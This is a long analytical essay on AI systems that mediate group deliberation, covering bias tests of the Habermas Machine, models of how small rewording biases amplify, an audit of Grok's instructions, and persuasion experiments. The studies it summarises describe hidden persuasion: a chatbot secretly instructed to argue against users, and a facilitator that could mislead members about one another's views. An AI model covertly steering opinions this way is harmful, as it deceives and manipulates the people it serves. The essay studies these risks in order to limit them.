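The evidence is strong for the first two and marginal for the other three. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

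Groups might shift in the same direction because the same arguments persuade most people who think about them, or because they all use the same model. A simple left-wing bias in the model doesn't explain the shifts well, since support for national pride also rose. A tendency to favour whatever position the question states would explain them better, because all five shifts were towards agreement, though childcare would be an exception.

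Participants' opinions can shift in the same direction without the AI causing it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people moved against police use of live facial recognition and against work requirements for Medicaid, by about a third of a point on each issue on a seven-point scale. Participants were randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot first or not, and opinions shifted this way in both cases. Every group in the virtual assembly used the AI, so Tessler and colleagues could not make this comparison and had to look for bias in another way.

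### The test for model bias

The researchers used the same software that had measured the minority's weight, which places each text on a line between disagreement and agreement with a position. For each group and question, they found the median of the members' opinions and calculated what fraction of the machine's statements lay on the "agree" side of it. If a group read eight statements and six were on the "agree" side, its "agree bias" was 0.75. They then tested whether groups with a higher score had more members who changed their view to agreement.

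The estimated slope was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07 and a *P* value of 0.152. Read as proportions, this means that if all of a group's statements leaned towards agreement, 11 percentage points more of its members would switch to agreeing than if all its statements leaned the other way. If there were no relationship, chance would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 15% of the time, which is too often to count as evidence of bias by the usual standard.

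The result is also weak evidence that there was no bias. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.25, and its upper end is larger than any of the shifts in the assembly. If the true slope were 0.11, a test this imprecise would reach significance only about a third of the time. The 2024 paper's summary states that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI", a stronger claim than the result supports. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report only that the test found no statistical relationship. They add that it is difficult to ensure that a model's errors do not subtly bias its output, and they want researchers to develop such measures further and track them as systems change.

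Even with a larger sample, the test could not detect a bias that affects all groups equally, because it compares groups with one another. If the model pushed every group's statement on prisons the same distance towards agreement, there would be no difference between groups to correlate with their change of opinion. The score would still be a noisy measure of position, which tends to pull the estimated slope towards zero, and it would still ignore the quality of the reasons. A statement could sit exactly at a group's median and still give one side the better arguments.

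Even a clearly positive slope would be hard to interpret, because the machine revises its statements in response to critiques. If a group is already moving towards agreement, its critiques may shift the statements in the same direction.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Random assignment would remove most of these difficulties. Researchers would recruit people from one population, give them the same questions and procedure, and vary only who or what writes the statements. A full experiment could have seven conditions.

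| Condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| People answer the survey twice and do nothing else | How much opinions change when people are simply asked again |
| Members read one another's opinions | The effect of exposure without a shared text |
| A trained person writes the statements | The effect of the procedure without a model |
| Model A writes them | The effect of the procedure with that model |
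| Model B writes them, with the same instructions | Whether the choice of model changes the result |
| Model A has instructions to lean towards agreement | How far a known bias moves people |
| Model A has instructions to lean towards disagreement | The same, in the other direction |

If support for reducing the prison population rose by 15 points under the human mediators and under both models, the likely cause would be the participants' own reasons or the procedure. If it rose by 15 points with model A and 5 with model B, at least 10 points would depend on the choice of model. The two deliberately slanted conditions would show whether the experiment could detect steering. Without them, a finding of no difference would be as ambiguous as the existing one.

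The human mediators are essential because two models may share a bias, and comparing the models would not reveal it. Human mediators are also biased, but their biases are more likely to cancel out.

The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. Researchers have to treat each group as one observation, because its members all read the same statements. If the average change in support varies between groups with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting a difference of 5 points between two conditions with 80% probability takes about 250 groups in each. With groups of five, seven conditions would need almost 9,000 people. The experiments in the 2024 paper had 5,734 in total. Having each group discuss several questions would reduce the number needed. The charity experiments in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* come closest to this design, but they measured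 how groups divided money, not what members thought about policy.

### How a small bias could grow

An experiment of that kind would measure the effect of one session, but a bias might build up if people keep exchanging opinions through the same model. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) study this possibility for social networks, where language models already help people write posts and interpret other people's.

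In the first part of the study, nine models edited posts on contested topics to improve them, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. The models still shifted the posts' positions in consistent directions. Google's Gemma 3, for example, shifted posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism. The agree-bias test looked for the same kind of tendency in the Habermas Machine. The direction was only moderately related to the opinion a model gave when asked directly (a correlation of 0.41), so asking a facilitator for its own opinion is a poor way to predict how it will reword other people's. Classifiers scored these posts, and no readers were involved.

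To work out the consequences, the researchers extended a standard model of social influence by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen. Each person *i* has an opinion *x*ᵢ between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). At each step, everyone forms a new opinion from two ingredients, the opinion they started with and the opinions they perceive other people to have:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = λᵢ × *x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) × Σ *w*ᵢⱼ × *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*))

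Here λᵢ is person *i*'s stubbornness, the weight they give to their starting opinion. *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of person *i*'s attention that goes to person *j*, and each person's shares add up to 1. The function *f* is the AI's contribution, which turns the opinion a person holds into the one that others perceive. Without AI, *f*(*x*) = *x*, and the equation is Friedkin and Johnsen's original.

In the simplest version, the AI pulls every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point ν:

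*f*(*x*) = *m* × *x* + (1 − *m*) × ν

If *m* is 0.9, the AI keeps nine-tenths of the original position and replaces the rest with ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare this to an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everyone and never changes their mind. They prove that opinions then settle at a single equilibrium. If everyone is equally stubborn and each person receives as much attention in total as they give, the average opinion at that equilibrium is:

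[λ × *x̄* + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*) × ν] / [1 − *m*(1 − λ)]

where *x̄* is the average starting opinion.

Suppose the five residents' opinions on votes at 16 start at the values below, which average 0.5. Each resident weights all five opinions equally, including their own, and has a stubbornness of 0.2. The AI has *m* = 0.9 and ν = 0.8, so it changes the average opinion by only 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03 the first time it rewords everyone's opinions.

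| Resident | Start | Equilibrium without AI | Equilibrium with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Ben | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Carla | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Dev | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Elsa | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The final shift in the average is 0.086, nearly three times the initial bias. If 0.5 is the line between opposing and supporting the change, the residents remain split three to two without AI but become unanimous with it. The facilitator would look very successful to anyone who considered only the rise in agreement.

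The amplification takes time, however. After one exchange, the average has moved by 0.024, less than the bias itself, and after two by 0.041. Elsa doesn't cross the midpoint until the ninth exchange. A procedure with one draft and one revision is too short for much amplification, so the danger is greater where people communicate through the same model for months.

Stubbornness also limits it. The multiplier on the initial bias is:

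(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)]

Raising stubbornness (λ) from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the multiplier from 2.9 to 0.9, and at that value the network slightly reduces the bias. The multiplier cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, however weak the AI's pull is. This limit is 4 for the residents, whose stubbornness is 0.2, and 9 for people with a stubbornness of 0.1.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real networks, including one of about 80,000 Twitter users. They estimated the effects of rewording from Gemma's edits. When 60% of users let the model edit their posts, the long-run shift in average opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the initial bias. The largest shifts occurred where opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the minority.

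These results come from a model of people that assumes readers take the reworded opinion at face value and never learn to discount it. They show how amplification could happen, but nobody has yet measured it on a real platform.

### One line in the instructions

The same researchers examined where such a bias might come from in a deployed product. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button that asks its model, Grok, to provide context. X has published the instructions Grok receives, so the researchers could reproduce the feature. They ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Each explanation contained three claims, for a total of 1,170, and another model classified each claim by the side it supported.

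For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements, Grok was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one.

They then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. The third, which asked for "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives, accounted for most of the difference, though it didn't mention abortion. Without it, Grok no longer favoured either side to a statistically significant degree.

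The posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic, and the audit measured what Grok wrote, not whether it changed anyone's mind. But the method would suit a facilitator well. Before any resident takes part, a council could run the same set of opinions through its system with each instruction removed in turn, to see which instructions change the balance of the statements.

### Reconsidering or moving together

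Participants' answers can also provide evidence about what kind of change took place. The averages may look the same whether a group's members all moved a little towards the middle or changed places after hearing one another's reasons. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called opinion mixing that distinguishes the two.

It uses a statistic called Kendall's τ. Take every pair of participants and check whether the one who was more in favour before the discussion is still more in favour afterwards. Then:

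τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that nobody has changed places, and lower values mean that more pairs have swapped. In the equilibrium with AI, the residents' opinions have moved much closer together and all five are now in favour, but the order is still Amira, Ben, Carla, Dev, Elsa, so τ is 1. Now suppose the same five final opinions belonged to different people, with Ben most in favour, followed by Dev, Amira, Carla and Elsa. The average and spread would be the same, but three of the ten pairs would have swapped, so τ would be (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Dev would have become one of the strongest supporters, which simple compression cannot explain.

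Goyal and colleagues applied the measure to two large online deliberations about technology policy, which Stanford researchers ran with Meta. The first had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. An automated moderator managed the speaking queue but did not write statements. Control groups answered the same surveys without joining a discussion.

Without the controls, deliberation would have appeared to change opinions much more than it did. On the typical question in the first event, τ was 0.248 for people who had deliberated and 0.296 for those who had not. This means that about 38% of pairs swapped order after deliberation, but 35% swapped without it, because people don't answer a survey the same way twice. The additional mixing was small but consistent, appearing on 69 of 71 questions in the first event and 41 of 44 in the second.

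Disagreement also fell among the controls on almost every question, so being asked twice was enough to make opinions converge slightly. After deliberation, disagreement rose on 28 of the 71 questions in the first event and fell on the rest. A drop in disagreement between two surveys is therefore poor evidence that a discussion had any effect. Deliberation that works well may also leave a group more divided on some questions.

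Mixing does not always show that people genuinely reconsidered their views. People who leave a discussion confused will also answer less consistently, which lowers τ. A machine could also produce mixing if its arguments persuaded only some members. But a group that converges with no more mixing than a control group should be examined more closely, because its members may have moved toward one another without reconsidering. Tessler and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could calculate τ for the Habermas Machine experiments.

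Goyal and colleagues also tried to trace changes in opinion to what participants had said. In a third event, with 617 participants from American colleges, they had a language model classify 6,232 statements from 116 small groups. Groups that heard more support for a proposal moved towards it, and so did members who had not spoken about it. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their points with examples or anecdotes, but not when they introduced new ideas. The researchers caution that this doesn't establish that the discussion caused the changes, since people may have spoken in favour of a proposal because the briefing materials had already persuaded them.

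A similar analysis could help show whether an AI facilitator changed members' opinions. The facilitator would be the more likely cause if opinions followed arguments that appeared only in its text, while opinions that followed reasons given by other members would support the explanation that members persuaded one another.

### Whether models move people as deliberation does

If a model changes people's opinions, it may change them in the same way a good discussion would have. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested this by using Deliberative Polls as a standard. In a Deliberative Poll, a representative sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced materials, talks in small groups, questions experts with competing views, and then answers the same survey again.

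The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls and recruited 4,088 Americans to chat with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a set of these proposals, and the rest talked about travel. None of the models had instructions to persuade.

Proposals that gained support in the Deliberative Polls also tended to gain support after the chats. The correlation was statistically significant for questions about both American politics and AI policy, but it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some much more than others.

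However, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was essentially unchanged after the chats, whereas it shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the Deliberative Polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear, which opponents in a discussion are less likely to do, but they did not test this explanation.

This is moderately reassuring because it makes it more plausible that informed discussion would have moved opinions in the same direction as the virtual assembly did, although the topics and the country were different. But the models may be similar either because they all convey the same good arguments or because they share a bias that happens to match the polls on these proposals. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that a Deliberative Poll is not a neutral standard either, since somebody has to choose its experts and briefing materials.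 They advise against training models to match the polls, because a model that departs from them may sometimes reflect better information.

### How far a machine can move people

Persuasion experiments help to bound the risk, since a facilitator that accidentally favors one side should have less effect than an AI that is trying to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations with people in Britain. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, the AI moved people about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. That was 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, even though the debaters had picked the issues and prepared for hours.

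The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. An AI limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

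This suggests that a facilitator's influence depends heavily on how much it writes. A system that writes one 130-word statement has little opportunity to overwhelm anyone, but a live facilitator that writes several times as much as its group works under conditions closer to those of the successful persuader.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied hidden persuasion in everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for a month. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

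| What participants experienced | Shift in opinion, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden arguments during ordinary use | 0.034 |
| A task to discuss social media with a secretly slanted chatbot | 0.168 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

On a simple measure of support for a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden arguments shifted support by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21. One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw a mention of it. The mentions were also brief, and even users who saw them shifted far less than those who had the open conversation. Although the arguments were supposed to be subtle, users of the secretly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased.

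The smallest of these figures is a poor guide to deliberation. Hidden persuasion failed largely because people were busy with something else, but participants in a deliberation have come to discuss the issue on which a facilitator might be biased. The middle row is a closer match. In this side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly presented it in a positive light, and compared them with people whose chatbot gave a balanced account. The slant moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

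That is a reasonable first guess at what a deliberately slanted facilitator could do in one session. An honest organiser's facilitator should usually have a smaller effect, because any slant would be accidental and the other members' opinions would compete with it. But participants may give a statement more weight when it is presented as their group's view than when it comes from a chatbot.

Most of the effect of persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This somewhat eases the worry that a biased facilitator will permanently change what a population thinks. That reassurance matters much less if the group votes the same afternoon, because the decision will remain after the opinions behind it have moved back.

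## When an agreement drafted by a machine belongs to the group

Experiments can estimate how far a facilitator moved a group, but they can't show whether the resulting agreement is still the group's own. A misleading phrase may move a group less than a good argument that nobody had thought of. Deciding which kinds of influence are compatible with the agreement being the group's own requires a view of what agreement is for. Much of the dispute over AI facilitators draws on the view of Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom Google DeepMind named its system.

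### Agreement that rests on reasons

Jürgen Habermas, who wrote *Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), distinguished strategic action from communicative action. *The theory of communicative action* (2005), a chapter on his work, explains that someone who acts strategically wants to succeed and treats others as objects to manipulate, while someone who acts communicatively wants mutual understanding and treats them as subjects. A Tufts University guide to Habermas gives threatening or paying somebody as examples of strategic action.

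Suppose Amira wants Dev to support lowering the voting age to 16. She could promise to back his campaign for a new bus stop, or she could show him research on how 16-year-olds vote in Austria, which lowered its voting age in 2007. Dev might agree either way. But if he agrees in exchange for the bus stop, he has no reason to support the change once the stop is built, and neither of them has learned whether the change is wise. If the Austrian research persuades him, he can explain his view, and a better study could change his mind again. Habermas wanted political agreement to depend on the "unforced force of the better argument", which leaves people free to examine the argument and reject it.

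On his account, someone who asserts something implies that it is true, that it is right by standards the listener could accept, and that she means it, and the listener can challenge any of these claims. Elsa could ask Amira for evidence that many 16-year-olds pay tax, deny that paying tax entitles anyone to vote, or doubt that Amira cares about tax at all. Amira would owe her a response each time. A group statement also contains claims, but if Elsa challenges a sentence that a model wrote, no resident has committed to defending it.

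Strategic action can also be hidden. Habermas distinguished manipulation, in which one party knowingly deceives another, from systematically distorted communication, in which people also deceive themselves and believe they are reaching an understanding. These categories describe people's attitudes, so they don't apply directly to software. Still, a facilitator with an unnoticed bias can have a similar effect, because the residents' agreement then depends partly on that bias and not only on their reasons, even though nobody is trying to manipulate them.

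### Objections to machine-written agreement

Habermas is in some ways an odd namesake. He used an early version of his distinction to criticise technocracy, or government by scientific experts and bureaucrats (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jürgen Habermas*). Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine's designers also misread him. They credit him with the idea that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. But Habermas only asked people to be open to agreement, since otherwise they would merely be trying to impose their positions, and in 2022 he described consensus as "unattainable". By his standards, a discussion that ends in disagreement can still be good. Palomo Hernández thinks the machine's design makes agreement a necessary output, because the machine exists to produce statements that people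 endorse.

Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine removes argument between people. Participants work in private and never defend a position to somebody who disagrees. The system works from the preferences they bring, whereas deliberation should help people consider what they ought to prefer. Habermas also required that people be able to challenge any outcome later, and the procedure itself. In the experiments, a language model wrote the questions from the researchers' examples, and the researchers removed those they thought likely to provoke extreme or offensive comments, so participants had no say over the agenda. As Palomo Hernández accepts, an organiser could easily change this by letting residents choose the question.

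Parts of this criticism go too far. The machine always returns a statement, but members need not agree with it, and in the first set of experiments about six in ten groups were still not unanimous at the end. The statements also include members' reasons, so members can learn why others disagree. But they can't question one another. Dev cannot ask Elsa which adult duties she has in mind, and Elsa never has to work out an answer. The selection step also favours whichever statement members like best, so an accurate record of a deep disagreement will be chosen only if they prefer it to a more soothing one.

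In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Henrik Skaug Sætra is more concerned with what people gain from dealing with one another. Sætra imagines participants in separate pods who interact only with the machine, and doubts that this counts as deliberation. Disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand the values behind an opponent's position, so a procedure that avoids friction may also lose the most useful part of deliberation. The 2024 experiments measured endorsement and agreement, but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another. The machine may have found a "linguistic compromise" that left the underlying tensions in place. Sætra also sees a risk in how impartial the machine's statements seemed, because people who think a text is neutral have less reason to examine it.

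In surveys after the experiments, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, according to Tessler and colleagues (2026). This is some evidence that they understood those viewpoints, though not proof, and it doesn't show that they thought any better of the people who held them.

Sætra's criticism raises the question of whether people who must live with a decision have a right to a human listener. The political theorist Lowry Pressly is working on a related paper, described in a public abstract from Stanford Political Science, about what people may lose, and gain, when machines become partners in democratic deliberation. A facilitator that only drafts text is not a partner in that sense, and it would be odd to claim a right to have a human do the drafting. But if Dev loses the vote, the residents who outvoted him owe him a reason, and they can't give him a good one if they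 know his view only from half a sentence in a summary. He can fairly demand that they listen to him, which a model may help them do but can't do for them.

Lazar and Manuali (2024) raise the objection with the clearest practical consequence in *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* They would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions but allow them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account. Habermas made a similar distinction, as Hélène Landemore recounts in *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?* In his account, parliaments, courts and agencies have to justify and make decisions, while a looser public discussion, which he called "wild", supplies the ideas and sets the agenda.

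Lazar and Manuali doubt that approval at the end can fix problems in the earlier steps. If a model has discarded most of the options, voting on the rest doesn't give people control over what was discarded. Vague statements may also hide disagreement. A second run on the same opinions may produce a different text, whereas a careful recount of the same ballots should give the same result. They also ask what reason a minority has to accept the outcome. After an ordinary vote, an official can tell the losing side that every ballot counted equally under a rule that everyone knew in advance. If a model selected a statement Elsa dislikes as the best expression of the group's view, it is much less clear what anyone could tell her.

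### Proposals, absent citizens and mass deliberation

Tessler and colleagues accept more of this than the critics' tone suggests. In their 2026 paper, they explain that they intend the system's statements as proposals that participants can criticise, refine, approve or reject, not as binding policies. Because their definition of common ground includes settled disagreement, a statement could also record where the group differs and set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation.

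This answers the claim that agreement is the only possible output, though the system still has to select texts that record disagreement when it finds disagreement. The reply about proposals is less complete. Even if everyone is free to reject it, a finished draft in the group's name has an advantage over anything a tired resident might write afterwards. A council may also treat the draft as more than a proposal. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. A council that doesn't know how a model produced a statement can hardly judge how much weight to give it.

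Tessler and colleagues also note that a decision may affect far more people than took part in discussing it, so organisers have to weigh the benefits of meeting in person against the disadvantage to everyone left out. Their paper opens with the reform of the American system for allocating donated kidneys, where the drawback was delay. The organisers encouraged everyone affected to share their views, and the resulting formula, with ten variables, won wide praise from medical practitioners and patient groups. The process took 20 years, while patients waited for kidneys. It isn't clear how much of that time went on combining opinions, the part a machine could speed up.

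Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, defend AI facilitation for large populations but concede even more to the critics. They accept that language models should be kept at a distance from formal decisions. They also warn that a system that manufactures consensus may produce agreement without the civic learning that makes agreement valuable and gives people reason to be bound by it. But they argue that not everyone would get good human discussion without AI. Town halls favour people with time and confidence, citizens' assemblies typically seat 50 to 200, and online argument often takes place on platforms built to hold people's attention. They see the choice as between AI designed for good deliberation and AI designed for engagement.

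That is a good argument for building better places to talk, but it supports using a model to run the discussion more than using one to write the group's conclusion. On Stanford's online platform, participants talk to one another by video while software moderates. Tessler and colleagues cite a study in which participants rated such discussions about as highly as ones with human moderators. Much of Sætra's criticism would not apply to these discussions, because people still talk to each other.

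In the published chapter *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, Landemore gives "a qualified yes" to the question of whether AI can help bring good deliberation to the masses. Deliberation breaks down somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred participants, so Landemore proposes settling for an approximation of everyone deliberating together. Many people could work on different parts of a question while algorithms handle the complexity, or many randomly selected assemblies could expose their members to the full range of views over time.

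Yet Landemore rejects using AI merely to aggregate raw opinions, and gives DeepMind's early work on building consensus from written answers as an example. Such aggregation may give a much richer picture of public opinion than a poll does, and a good starting point for deliberation. But on Landemore's theory, laws are legitimate only if they come from an exchange of reasons among equals, because people have a right to understand the reasons behind rules that bind them. The case for mass deliberation therefore doesn't automatically support having a machine write the agreement.

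None of these writers defends letting a machine make binding decisions. They disagree about whether a statement can belong to people who approved it one by one, after a machine relayed their reasons to one another.

### Five standards for a group's own agreement

A statement might belong to the group if every claim in it traces to someone's contribution, if it represents all members equally well, if another competent facilitator would have produced much the same result, if members can freely reject it, or if they endorse it. Each standard gives the right answer only in some cases.

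Tracing claims to contributions is the easiest test to apply. It exposes the invented claim that all the residents want young people to have more say in how the town is run. But the majority summary passes because every sentence in it comes from a resident, even though it leaves out Dev's and Elsa's reasons. The test can also rule out a good idea. Suppose the facilitator suggests letting 16-year-olds vote only in town elections at first. Dev realises that this would show whether his worry about parents' influence is justified, and Amira starts arguing for it. The proposal is then theirs, but it fails the test because no resident thought of it.

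Requiring a statement to represent everyone equally well would rule out the majority summary but would allow "Residents hold a range of views on votes at 16, and all of them care about young people", which represents the five equally well because it contains almost nothing about any of them. The standard also works badly when people learn. If the Austrian research persuades Dev to drop his argument, a statement that still gives the argument a fifth of the space misreports the group, but a measure based on members' first opinions would reward it. Habermas wanted better arguments to prevail, so treating people equally cannot require giving equal space to everything they said at the start.

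Another approach is to ask what a different facilitator would have done. At Yale, changing the moderator's script could move about a fifth of the votes, so the groups' decisions depended partly on the moderator. If several models and a trained person all summarize the residents' answers as a three-to-two split with one conditional supporter, the choice of facilitator probably mattered little. Their wording can differ because, as Revel and Pénigaud argue, there is more than one reasonable way to represent the same opinions.

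Comparing the results of different facilitators works well for detecting influence, but it is a poor way to decide whether the group should accept that influence. Competent facilitators may share a bias, such as a preference for agreement, and their results will then match because of the bias. An unusual result may also be legitimate. A different mediator at Camp David might have obtained no agreement, but the one that Begin and Sadat signed was still theirs, because each could have refused it.

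The power to refuse seems more important in that case. Suppose the residents vote in secret, and the council will receive their five original answers if they reject the statement. Elsa can then refuse it without annoying anyone or losing her say. But people can only use this power if they notice a problem. HABERMOLT users could revise whatever their agents had written, but few did.

Rejecting a draft also usually leaves someone worse off. If the voting age simply stays at 18 when the residents fail to agree, Elsa can refuse every draft and get what she wants, while Amira loses each time. Begin and Sadat also had something to lose, since either could have gone home without a deal. A workable standard would require that nobody punish a member for refusing and that members know what will happen if they refuse, but it could not ensure that refusing leaves everyone equally well off.

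Habermas's demand for continuing challenge implies that members may also need to reject a statement later, which is difficult if the group no longer exists. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on deliberation and on choosing participants by lot, and should pay more attention to lasting publics. The five residents can meet again and withdraw their statement, but a thousand strangers who approved one online last spring have probably lost touch, and the council may go on quoting it.

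Endorsement remains the most natural standard, and it works well when people can check what they are endorsing. If the residents approve a text that gives the count and all five reasons, each of them can confirm at least one part of it firsthand. But the proposal about town elections shows how endorsement can fail. Suppose the facilitator writes that the group is "coming round to" a trial in town elections, although nobody wants one. Amira, Ben and Carla accept it because they think Dev and Elsa need the concession. Dev and Elsa accept it because they think the majority has offered it. All five endorse the trial because the facilitator gave each of them a false idea of what the others wanted.

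### Endorsement by people the process has changed

Correcting the residents' beliefs about one another would solve that problem. A harder problem is that people endorse a statement just after the process has influenced them, so a facilitator that can change what they think can also produce the approval that would justify its work.

In the worked example based on Tsirtsis and colleagues' equation, a slight bias in the rewording was enough to make Elsa narrowly support votes at 16. She would then sincerely endorse a statement in favour of it. Her agreement would show that the influence worked, but not whether it was acceptable.

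The organiser can't solve this problem by returning to her first opinion. If only first opinions counted, nobody could learn from a discussion, and Dev's change of mind over the Austrian research would count as damage. People deliberate partly so they can change their minds. The organiser needs to distinguish good changes from bad ones, and she can't use endorsement to do this because people endorse their new opinions after both kinds of change.

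The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar circle in politics. He took from critical theory, Habermas's tradition, the principle that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. Williams had coercive power in mind, such as a regime that teaches its subjects to approve of it. An AI facilitator coerces nobody, so a weaker principle seems right here. Elsa's new opinion is still her opinion, and the other residents would insult her if they ignored it in favour of what she might otherwise have thought. But the facilitator's operator cannot use her approval as evidence that the facilitator treated her well.

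One could instead ask Elsa whether she would keep her new opinion if she knew how she had come to hold it. She could be content to learn that the Austrian research had changed her mind, but would probably be less content if the cause was that the facilitator kept putting the supporters' reasons first. This test fits Habermas's account, since hidden strategic action usually works only while it stays hidden. The test also explains why other members' influence is less troubling. Elsa came to hear their reasons, and if one persuades her, she can usually say which.

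This is a better question than whether she agrees, but the process may influence her answer to it too. Tessler and colleagues note that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint. That is reassuring about open pressure, but it doesn't rule out subtler influence, because most people whose opinions were shifted by a slanted writing assistant didn't notice the slant. Checking for subtler influence takes evidence from outside the process, such as the opinions of similar groups that worked without the model, or the members' own opinions some weeks later. The later opinions are imperfect evidence, since members may change their minds again because they have forgotten a good argument.

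### Understanding one another and agreeing

Some of the dispute comes from treating understanding and agreement as the same aim. The German word Habermas used for the goal of communicative action, *Verständigung*, can mean either, but people can reach one without the other. Amira may explain Elsa's view to Elsa's satisfaction and still think the view is wrong. All five residents may accept the sentence about schools without knowing why the others did.

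When the aim is understanding, Elsa can judge whether the facilitator has succeeded, because she knows what she meant. This gives the facilitator considerable freedom over how the discussion runs. It may ask for examples, translate, slow people down, or have Amira restate Elsa's view until Elsa is satisfied. It has no reason to push anyone's position in either direction. Any change in position should come from what members learn from one another. It seems possible in practice to improve a discussion without pushing positions. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which a model's suggested rephrasings improved political conversations without shifting people's attitudes to policy.

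Accurate reporting may not be enough when the aim is agreement. None of the residents' answers contains terms that all five could accept, so somebody has to suggest some. A facilitator may therefore influence the content of an agreement more than when it is only helping people understand one another. So members need more control. They have to know that the terms are a proposal from the facilitator, and they have to be able to refuse them.

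A sentence that helps a group reach agreement can still misrepresent a member's view. Suppose Elsa says that the vote should come with the other duties of an adult, and the facilitator writes that she wants young people to be ready for responsibility. Amira would find this easier to accept than Elsa's actual claim, so it could be a useful step towards an agreement if Elsa is willing to adopt it. But it is wrong as an account of her view, because she would still want the voting age to be 18 even if a 16-year-old were perfectly ready. Amira would leave thinking that better schooling might change Elsa's mind.

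The two aims also need different measures of success. A discussion can improve understanding and still leave the group more divided. For example, Ben might learn that Elsa objects on principle and that no compromise on schools will satisfy her. A system that selects text by how much endorsement it gets would score this result lower than a vague sentence that both of them liked.

Understanding also takes practice. DemNext's *New Paper: Deliberative Muscles & AI* introduces work by Claudia Chwalisz and colleagues, who argue that citizens' assemblies both produce recommendations and let people exercise the civic capacities on which democracy depends. If restating an opponent's view fairly is one of these capacities, a model that does all the restating may help members understand each other during the meeting without making them better at doing it themselves. A facilitator meant to build these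 capacities should leave more of the restating to the members, even if its own summaries would be quicker and clearer.

The group's task should determine which aim takes priority. Tessler and colleagues observe that people trying to resolve a conflict may need trust and empathy most, while a political or business group may mainly need a text. If the five residents are only advising the council, they have little need to agree, so the facilitator has little justification for proposing compromises. If they are writing rules for a youth council they will run together, they need terms they can all accept, and a facilitator that never suggested any would be of limited use. Either way, the organiser should tell them the aim before they begin, because people who came to explain themselves to one another have not authorised anyone to present the facilitator's text as their agreement.

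## Rules and tests that limit the facilitator's influence

A group can let a facilitator do some jobs and refuse it others. The five residents might let a model type up what they say, but not suggest what they should agree on. They have to decide this before they start, because a model with permission to "help the discussion" can go from recording views to proposing terms within a single message, and the residents may not notice.

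### Roles a group can grant

| Role | How the model could mislead the group | What the group needs |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe or translate | Elsa's "I can't accept that" becomes "I can accept that" | A transcript that each speaker can correct |
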